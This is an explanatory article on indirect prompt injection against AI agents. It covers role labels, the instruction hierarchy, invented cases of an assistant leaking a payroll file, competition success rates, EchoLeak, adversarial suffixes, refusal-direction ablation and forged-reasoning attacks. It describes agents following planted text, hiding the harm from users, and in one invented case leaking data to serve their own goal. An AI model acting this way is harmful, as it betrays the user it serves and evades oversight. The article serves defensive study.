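# How AI systems are manipulated into harm through their inputs, and whether they are thereby convinced

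## How text becomes action in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can send an e-mail, buy something, delete a file or run a program. People use agents to sort mail, write software and browse the web. To do this, an agent has to read material that strangers wrote, and a stranger who controls part of it can sometimes get the agent to do harm. In the best-known form of this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, text gains more authority over a model than its source should have.

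When a clerk hands company secrets to a swindler, we can usually find out whether the swindler tricked him, bullied him or talked him into it. It is much less clear which of these descriptions, if any, fits a language model. Attackers use inputs ranging from strings of characters that no reader could understand to arguments that a thoughtful person might accept. What happens between the incoming text and the resulting action determines whether a manipulated model has in any sense been convinced, and how it differs from a model that does harm on its own account. The outward steps of that process are easy to follow.

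### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first turns the text into a list of whole numbers, each standing for one entry in the model's vocabulary. Given the list so far, the model computes a probability for every entry that could come next:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again. This procedure produces everything an agent writes, including the commands to its tools. The list is the model's only input, so it holds a developer's rules, a user's question and a stranger's e-mail alike, and these differ only in their wording, position and surrounding text.

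Developers train models on labelled conversations so that the models can distinguish text from different sources. OpenAI has published harmony, the labelling scheme its open gpt-oss models use. It has five roles: system and developer for the instructions that come with the product, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for what tools send back. A special token opens each message, a header names the role, and other special tokens mark where the content begins and ends. These tokens have their own numbers in the vocabulary and sit in the same list as the words.

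According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a label is supposed to tell the model who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to generate next. The user label marks text from outside that needs a response, while the tool label marks material that the model should take into account but never obey. Only training enforces these distinctions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software keeps program code strictly separate from data. An agent's context instead mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary. A label shifts the model's predictions, but other features of the text can shift them back, because models often rely on how a passage sounds.

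Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, describes a hidden chain of thought that users and developers see at most in summary. In the harmony format, this reasoning is another message in the stream, under the assistant role and marked as part of the "analysis" channel. It is hidden only from people, and each sentence of it becomes input for the model's next sentence and for the action that follows. An e-mail can therefore affect what a model does both directly and through the reasoning the model writes after the e-mail enters the stream. The software normally drops the old reasoning once the model has given its final answer, but keeps it after a tool call because the model may be halfway through a plan.

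### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's programming agent works. The same loop, with different tools, also works for an assistant that handles email. Suppose the user types a request to deal with today's email.

1. The program around the model, often called the harness, builds the prompt. It puts in the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, each under its role.
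2. The model generates tokens. It may write a few lines of reasoning, to the effect that it needs to see the inbox, and then a tool call, which is a short structured text with the name of the mail tool and the messages to fetch. A special token ends the call, and generation stops.
3. The harness carries out the call. This is the step at which text becomes action.
4. The mail tool returns the sender, subject and body of each message. The harness adds all of this to the end of the stream, under the tool role.
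5. The harness runs the model again on the whole stream, which is now longer. The next output might be a reply to a customer, or a call to open a file.
6. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. Then the turn is over.

The old prompt is always an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin notes this because it lets the provider reuse computation it has already done. It also means that a stranger's e-mail that arrives at step 4 is part of the input to every later decision in that turn, of which there may be hundreds. The e-mail stays in the input in later turns too, because the harness sends the history along, including tool calls. The harness replaces the history with something shorter only when the conversation grows too long for the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can handle at once.

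In the Model Spec, OpenAI notes that some tool calls, such as sending an e-mail, are difficult or impossible to reverse, and asks for extra care with them. According to *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI often designs agents to ask a person to confirm before they send an e-mail or complete a purchase. In a product without such a check, the next few tokens the model generates determine whether the action happens.

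### Two trained barriers

Developers have tried to train harm out of models in several ways, and two matter most here. One is refusal training, which targets harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes its traditional form, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to decline, depending on what the user seems to intend. This works well against openly malicious requests but is easily thrown off by a change of wording. The researchers tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with this kind of training, by asking in two different ways for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the drier version and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspect.

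For GPT-5 OpenAI moved the judgement from the request to the answer. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers and the training strengthens the ones that score well. Here each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

A clearly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A refusal that points to a safer alternative can still get a fair amount, because *h* also counts indirect help. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method made answers safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

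All of this is aimed at users who ask for something harmful. An agent's actions are harder to judge by their content. These safety policies cover private data, so a model might well refuse to mail salary records to a stranger. But mailing the payroll file to the firm's accountant is a routine monthly task, and the two tool calls may differ only in the address. Whether the act is harmful depends on who receives the file and who wanted it sent.

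The other barrier, the instruction hierarchy, addresses that second point by guarding against unauthorised sources. The idea goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which set out to fix a problem in how models ranked instructions. They often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. The paper compared two ways of teaching a model the right ranking: writing it into the system message and training the model on examples of it. Training gave much better results.

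In OpenAI's current version, root rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then the developer's, then the user's, then default guidelines. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone higher in the order has delegated authority to them. *Claude's Constitution*, the counterpart from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets different degrees of trust for Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users.

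OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the training now works. Researchers generate conversations in which a higher-ranking message contains a simple rule, such as to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break it. A short script checks the reply, and the model earns a reward if it kept the rule. The rules are simple so that a failure means the model ranked the messages wrongly, not that the rule was too hard to follow. The researchers use a script because a second model acting as judge could be wrong. After this training, GPT-5 Mini, a small model, rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between developer and user. Its score for general user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

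The same publication ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and says a model should follow lower-priority instructions only when they don't conflict with higher ones. This doesn't quite match the Model Spec, which gives tool output no authority. Under the ranking, a model may still follow an instruction from a tool if nothing above it conflicts. The difference matters for an agent that handles mail, because an emailed instruction to forward a file need not contradict anything the user or developer wrote. OpenAI also says that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, which helps to the extent that a model can recognize them.

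Delegation also causes trouble. A person who asks an assistant to deal with her email presumably wants it to do some of what the emails ask, such as sending a colleague the slides he is waiting for. She has handed over some authority without specifying how much. OpenAI warns users against this kind of request because telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for hidden malicious content to mislead the model.

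Both barriers are learned tendencies, and training can leave gaps in them. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Its reasons include that no training covers every situation and that a model can produce the right output in training for unintended reasons.

### Who attacks whom

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who uses a prompt to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

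In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is an outsider, meaning anyone who is neither the user nor the developer but whose text reaches the agent. According to Choi and colleagues, the outsider cannot edit the system prompt or the user's prompt, and can only write to places that the agent's tools will later read, such as an inbox, a web page or a comment on a software project. The injection is called "indirect" because the attacker's text reaches the agent through this retrieved material.

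Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in method. Some users disguise their message as system text to get past a refusal, and Ye and colleagues count this as prompt injection too, since the user claims authority he doesn't have. Other jailbreaks don't involve impersonation. The victims still differ, because a jailbroken model does what its user wants, while a hijacked agent works against the person who gave it the task. That person may never have seen the message responsible.

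OpenAI classifies prompt injection as a form of social engineering and compares it to phishing, in which fake emails trick people into giving away passwords. The comparison assumes that a model falls for a message in roughly the way a person does.

### Six invented cases

The following invented cases begin and end the same way and differ only in what happens in between. A woman at a small firm asks her AI assistant to deal with today's mail. The assistant can read her inbox, open the firm's files and send messages. A few minutes later, it sends the payroll file, with every employee's salary and bank details, to an outsider who has no right to it.

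In case 1, one of the e-mails contains a string of characters that is meaningless to human readers. The outsider used a computer to try a great many strings until he found one after which the model tends to produce the tool call he wanted.

Case 2. The e-mail contains an order to send the file, worded as if the user herself had given it.

In Case 3, the outsider has forged a message in which the firm's finance director claims to need the payroll file today. If the message were real, sending the file would be the right thing to do.

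In case 4, the outsider doesn't pretend to be anyone at the firm. He writes as if he is used to being obeyed, insists there is no time to check with anybody, and praises the assistant's competence, none of which is relevant to whether he should have the file.

In Case 5, the e-mail contains an argument that disclosing the file will prevent a greater harm to the firm's employees. Its facts are correct and most of its reasoning is good, but one inference is wrong, and so is the conclusion.

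In Case 6, a software supplier writes that an import failed because some staff records were incomplete, and that the ticket will stay open for now. Nobody urges the assistant to do anything. In its chain of thought, the assistant notes that the payroll file is confidential and that attaching it would be the quickest way to get the ticket closed, and it then attaches the file.

In the first five cases the outsider has steered the assistant into harm, in the sense that his input caused a harmful act that he wanted and that would not have happened without it. This definition does not specify how the input caused the act. Even a model that applied the instruction hierarchy perfectly would be safer in some of these cases than in others. It would disregard the order in Case 2. But the hierarchy allows tool output to inform the model, and a sender's name and an argument are both information, so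 a model could ignore every bare command in its inbox and still send the file in Cases 3 and 5.

Developers have given some thought to Case 5. Anthropic wants Claude's commitment to human oversight to withstand "attempts by people to convince Claude that harmful behavior is justified", which suggests that it expects arguments to have some effect on models. But this requirement covers only oversight and a few absolute prohibitions, so it doesn't apply to a leaked payroll file.

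OpenAI's Model Spec puts Case 6 in the same category of risk as the other cases. Its "misaligned goals" category covers an assistant that pursues the wrong objective because it is misaligned, misunderstood the task or was misled by a third party. This grouping is less useful for predicting what the assistant will do next, though it may seem fair to the employees whose bank details were leaked. In Case 2, the assistant would not have sent the file without the outsider's e-mail. Case 6 involves no such e-mail, and an assistant whose goal is to close the ticket may find another way to deliver the data if someone blocks the attachment.

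The tool call that sends the file could be identical in all six cases, so a log of the assistant's actions would not show which case had occurred. Each case raises two separate questions. The first is whether the assistant was convinced, meaning that it came to accept a claim because of the reasons offered for it, and acted on that claim. The second is whether it chose the harm, meaning that sending the file served a goal it was itself pursuing, and that it would have tried something else if this had failed.

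## Prompt injection: what it is and how often it works

Case 2, in which an e-mail contains an order written as if by the user, is the simplest kind of prompt injection and close to the original one. In 2022 people were building simple products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by putting a fixed instruction in front of whatever a customer typed. Some customers typed a new instruction, and the model would often follow that instead. Willison named the attack that September after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Two months later Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which distinguished attacks that give the model a different task from attacks that get it to reveal its hidden instructions.

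In these early cases, the attacker was the person at the keyboard, who could do little damage because the models had few tools. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described the more dangerous indirect form, in which an outsider plants the text. NIST, the American standards agency, also calls this form agent hijacking.

### The attack in symbols

Choi and colleagues have written the attack as an equation. They treat the model as a function that takes instructions and data and returns tool calls or an answer:

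LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

- I stands for the instructions, meaning the developer's system prompt and the user's request.
- D_T is trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates itself. In a mail tool this includes the sender's address as the mail service recorded it.
- D_U is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the subject and body of an e-mail.
- D_A is the attacker's text.
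- The sign ‖ means that one text sits inside another, so D_U ‖ D_A is an e-mail body with the attacker's text in it.
- The sign ≈ means that the two sides produce almost the same output.

The left side describes what happened, with the attacker's text in the e-mail, and the right side describes a hypothetical in which the same text was among the instructions. The attack succeeds when both give the same result. In Case 2, the assistant sends the payroll file just as it would if the woman had typed the order herself.

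This equation covers instruction injection. Choi and colleagues write a separate equation for forged data, such as a false sender's name, which passes as trusted data without changing the instructions.

The equation compares outputs, and different processes can produce the same output. Suppose the argument in Case 5 would influence the assistant equally whether it appeared in the user's request or in a stranger's email. The two sides of the equation would then match, even though the model never took the argument for an order. The meaningless string in Case 1 might also work in either place. Choi and colleagues also write that the model misreads the planted text as an instruction, but matching outputs don't establish that it did.

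We also can't tell an attack from ordinary helpfulness by the output alone, because the assistant may send a colleague his slides exactly as it would if the user had asked. Case 2 is an attack because the outsider had no right to give the order. A definition of prompt injection therefore has to mention what a source is entitled to do, as well as what its text causes.

### The confused deputy and the database

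Computer security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

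A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is misled into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler acted partly on the operators' authority and partly on the customer's, and had no way to separate the two. Hardy proposed that whoever names a file should also have to supply permission to use it. A customer without permission for the billing file could then not have made the compiler use it.

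The assistant in the payroll cases fits this description fairly well. It can open the file because the woman can, and the outsider, who can't, gets the assistant to do it for him. But the assistant is in a worse position than the old computer, which had a reliable record of which customer had typed the file name, though nobody had checked his permissions. A language model has no equally reliable record of who wrote a given sentence, only role labels and a trained tendency to respect them.

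Prompt injection has no known fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection, the database attack Willison compares it to. In SQL injection, a website inserts whatever a visitor enters as his name into a database command. The visitor enters punctuation that closes the name field, followed by a command of his own, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of a command, whatever characters it contains.

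In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that comparing the two attacks misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A language model has no place to put data that is separate from instructions. The Centre thought prompt injection might never be eliminated, and preferred to think of a model as an inherently confusable deputy. On that view, developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a model can do when that happens.

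Choi and colleagues add a more technical contrast between SQL injection and prompt injection. SQL injection works only if the attacker reproduces the database's punctuation exactly, whereas a model sometimes treats a rough imitation as the real punctuation. This can happen even where the surrounding software has flagged the punctuation as ordinary text, which is a standard precaution against SQL injection.

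People disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) states that nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case. One reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that some other design might not put everything into one stream of tokens. The reader seems right that nobody has ruled out such a design. But today's agents read a single stream, so for them the question is how often an attack works.

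### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, a security company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, held a public competition in late 2025 to measure how often prompt injection works. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States worked on it with several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of them, about 3.2%, succeeded.

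Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent had started on an ordinary task from a user. The last item the agent had retrieved, such as an e-mail or a code file, contained a blank for the participant to fill. The participant knew exactly which harmful act they had to get the agent to perform. The agent then had one turn to respond, which could include several tool calls.

The organisers built 41 such scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as mail or shopping services, 15 with programming agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The participant controls a marketing e-mail in the same inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

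In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent's reply concealed what had happened. The organisers added this condition because users tend to read little besides the final reply. A program checked the tool calls for the harmful act, and a language model checked the reply for any hint of the injection. In some scenarios the agent also had to give the user an innocent-sounding false reason for its action.

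Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. Because of the concealment rule, these rates are lower than the rates at which the agents carried out the harmful act. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried it out in about 16% of attempts and passed the check on its reply in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 passed that check in only 23.7% of the attempts in which it carried out the act, so it did so in around 2% of all attempts. The higher rates are the relevant ones for the woman whose payroll file is at stake.

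A success rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios a determined group can break. Attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but it failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (the organisers excluded four others from a trial round). Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each failed at least once in every scenario they faced. Successful attacks on each model continued at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

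Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation (r = −0.31) between attackers' success rates against models and the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. With so few models, the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A model's developer predicted the success rate better than its capability did, which suggests that the way a model is trained matters most. Among Anthropic's models, however, the larger ones were harder to fool.

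#### Attacks that carry over

The organisers then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to see which transferred. Attacks transferred mostly from the more resistant models to the less resistant ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download and run, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploits something general in the way models learn to follow instructions, while cruder attacks also work on weaker models. If so, a firm gains little protection by keeping secret which assistant it uses.

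An attack that had worked on a model did not always work on it again. The model generates text with some randomness, so the same malicious e-mail can succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

A few attacks also transferred between tasks. The largest family consisted of 63 nearly identical texts stating that the model was inside a simulation and presenting what looked like the simulation's controls. With only a few words changed, this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

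#### What the attackers wrote

To find out which kinds of text worked best, the researchers had language models label the attempts and reduced the labels to 27 strategies. Text written to look like the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. It was followed by telling the model to stop thinking critically (4.1%), promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%), and imitating the markers that separate one message from another (4.0%). Giving some justification for the harmful act was the most common strategy, with 138,511 attempts, and succeeded 3.5% of the time. Claims of urgency succeeded 3.3% of the time. Emotional appeals had the lowest rate, at 1.6%, though few participants tried them.

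The data are too weak to show that forged reasoning works better on models than offering them reasons. The average attempt combined four strategies, so a text that offered a justification usually did other things too, and the justification could be made up. Skilled participants may also have preferred certain strategies, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity. Apart from a few strategies with the lowest rates, the success rates are so close (roughly 3% to 4%) that any of these influences could have changed the order.

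#### What the rates stand for

Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Attackers could read the whole conversation before writing anything and knew the exact tool call they needed, whereas a real outsider would have to guess at both. The organisers also had developers turn off the extra filters that normally screen a model's input and output.

Ten of the 13 models ran without written reasoning, to keep the comparison fair to models that lack it. The study leaves unclear whether reasoning helps against injection. In the only direct comparison, 30% of the re-run attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without.

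Attackers, however, had only one message and could not follow up after seeing the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for one-turn attacks rather than estimates of what happens in real use. Even "upper bound" may be too strong, because the denominator includes every half-formed idea that beginners tried, and a more skilled group would have produced higher rates on the same models.

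The choice of denominator can change a reported success rate several times over. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, from spring 2025, with 1.8 million attacks and more than 62,000 successes. That is about 3.4%, but the article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, so the average must be based on a different count. Indirect attacks in that competition succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which at least indicates that planted text was more effective.

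### From one attempt to fifteen

An outsider can send more than one e-mail, so Gray Swan's later benchmark also measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. With *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, the formula gives a 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The reported figure is 2.0%.

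Rounding could account for much of this gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% over 15 attempts. But the gap is much wider for other models, where rounding hardly matters. Schneier on Security gives both figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for the older Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

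| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that the attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. According to The Space Lab, the benchmark for Opus 5 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. As a made-up example, if 27 of the scenarios were completely safe and attacks in the remaining one worked 5.6% of the time, the average success rate would be 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts in each scenario, the chance of at least one success would be 58% in the weak scenario and zero in the others, for an average of about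 2.1%. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but this example comes close to both published numbers.

Someone who runs an agent cannot tell from an average of 2.0% whether the risk is small everywhere or large in a few places. If the firm's way of handling mail is one of the weak spots, 15 e-mails could be enough for an attack to succeed.

Human persistence could also push the figure the other way, because the formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. An attacker who sees how the assistant responded and rewrites his message may do better on the tenth try than on the first.

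### The range at the end of 2026

By July 2026 the best models had become much harder to attack, at least on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and 43.9% against Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

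The ranking had changed again by December, when Gray Swan opened a public Frontier Hazard Tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.3% within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. A Gemini model had been the weakest in the Arena a year earlier, so a developer can apparently make its models much more resistant between generations.

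Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that anyone can download generally did worse, and a small firm might run these on its own machines without a large developer's filters.

A low score against an easy attack doesn't guarantee a low score against a hard one. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a new American developer of downloadable models, tried one fixed attack on 11 such models. The planted message posed as the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task before anything else, much as in Case 2. Success rates ranged from 0% to 45.4%. Kimi K3 had 0% on one set of tasks and 0.2% on the other, while the closely related Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7% on the tracker. The versions and set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but the difference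 in attacks probably explains much of the gap. Reflection warns that a 0% in its results means only that it observed no success with this attack.

Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam, Reflection's own model, with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but with repeated attempts the attacker could succeed at least once in most scenarios.

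How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which failed so often in a graphical interface, withstood every attack in a restricted programming environment. For web browsing, The Space Lab gives an attack success rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 without Anthropic's additional safeguards, and no successes in 129 scenarios with them. That is an impressive result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of situations, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%.

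Comparisons between developers' own documents are harder still. VentureBeat's comparison found that Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 come from Gray Swan's tests and an in-house browser test, while OpenAI used an in-house test of connections to other services. The best available comparisons therefore come from one company, Gray Swan, which also sells testing to the developers it ranks, although Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. An automated attacker's training may also skew comparisons. The one that tested Beam had been trained against Claude models, and Reflection advises caution in comparing models on that test.

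### Outside the laboratory

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks work on commercial products. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their firm's mail and documents. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. The employee does not need to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieves the e-mail along with internal files. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image link with confidential information in its address. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the information outside the firm.

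The display software acted on Copilot's text as soon as it showed it. No one clicked on anything, and Copilot never called a tool to send a message. An agent without permission to send e-mail can therefore still leak a file if another program acts on what it writes. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

Dziemian and colleagues cite similar demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, including one that planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory and another against the programming agent Devin. All of these came from people looking for flaws to report. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint reported injections on the open web, where anyone's agent might come across them.

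A web page with planted instructions shows that someone attempted an attack, but it is much harder to find out whether an agent read the page and obeyed. Victims may not know either. In the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its user no adequate sign of trouble in about half of the attempts in which it carried out the harmful action. A firm that has never noticed an attack could have a secure assistant, or one that sent out a file and reported nothing unusual.

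## Influence that bypasses reasons: meaningless strings and mistaken sources

Success rates measure how often planted text leads to a harmful act, but not how. The meaningless string in Case 1 and the bare order in Case 2 give the assistant no reason to send the payroll file. Anyone can download some current models, so researchers can examine, and even change, what happens inside them as they process such inputs.

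### Strings found by search

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a computer can find meaningless strings that get past refusal training. They put a row of arbitrary tokens after a harmful request and had a program change the row, a little at a time, to raise this probability:

P(opening words that agree to help | request ‖ string)

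At each step the program used the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacements would make it more likely to start by agreeing, tried many of them and kept the best. A model that has started by agreeing tends to continue, because its opening words are now part of its input. The program found the strings using public models, but some worked on many requests, and some also worked on commercial models that the researchers couldn't inspect.

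The outsider in Case 1 would run a similar search, but the target output would be a tool call instead of words of agreement. The program selects text only by how much it raises the probability of that output, regardless of meaning, even if part of the string happens to look like a sentence.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines what these strings do inside a model. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens to the one the model is working on. At the special tokens between the user's message and the answer, an unusually large share of this information came from the string, and less than usual came from the harmful request. The effect was strongest for strings that work on many requests. Encouraging it during the search produced strings that worked on more requests, and suppressing it inside the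 model weakened the attacks with little harm to the model's other work. So the request is still present, but it has much less influence over how the answer starts.

### The refusal direction

While a model processes a token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers often look for directions in these states. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and a hidden state can contain more or less of it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one that largely controls whether a model refuses. They took the average hidden state for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

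r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

To remove r from a hidden state h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it. With r̂ standing for r scaled to length one, that is

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

They did this at every layer and every token, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions from a public test set. Models that had refused nearly all of these instructions now refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests.

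Later work has kept the practical result but complicated its explanation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The hidden state carries a harmfulness signal at the request, and the signal that produces a refusal appears at the tokens that follow. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place, so the model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

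*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because a request is too vague, and finds a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them had much the same effect. Its proposed explanation is that all the kinds share a common core and differ mostly in the style of the refusal.

Zhao's finding fits well with the work on optimised strings, because the string outweighs the request's influence at the tokens after the request. A string may therefore stop a refusal without changing the model's assessment of what the user wants. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it explains jailbreaks better than Case 1. An assistant that sends the payroll file to the accountant every month may have no refusal to overcome. The string has to make it act, which depends on whatever leads a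 model to follow one piece of text and ignore another.

### Changing a model without any text

Activation steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states, or subtracting one, while the model runs. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) used this to look for the decision to follow planted instructions. He compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model followed an instruction inside a tool's output, and took the average difference in hidden states as his direction. Subtracting it from every token of tool output cut attack success rates on five models from 21–100% to 0–17%.

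Adding the direction had the opposite effect, raising attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Random directions of the same size never raised it. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) similarly reports that steering command-line agents one way suppressed harmful actions, while steering them the other way made them drift towards such actions.

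Steering is the extreme case of influence without reasons, since the added numbers contain no claim that a model could check or reject. It requires control of the computer that runs the model, which the outsider in the payroll cases doesn't have. The string in Case 1 may come fairly close to steering through text. Russinovich also searched for strings that would defeat his steered models, and although he knew exactly which direction he was subtracting, he succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. At least in those tests, a string could rarely make up for the signal he had removed.

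A sound argument also changes a model's hidden states, though, so we can't define bypassing reasons as changing those states. It is more useful to change either the reasons in a text or the rest of it, keep the other part fixed, and see what happens. Gibberish has no reasons to change, but text that imitates reasoning does, and Ye and colleagues have tried both changes on such text.

### Forged reasoning

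One attack places a passage written like a model's chain of thought inside a user's message or a web page. The passage concludes that the harmful act is allowed. A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning, so if it mistakes the passage for that reasoning, it is likely to act on the passage's conclusion too.

The first tests were attempts to jailbreak six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests, whether these came alone or with standard jailbreaks. Forged reasoning raised the compliance rate to between 17% and more than 80%, depending on the model, with an average of 60%.

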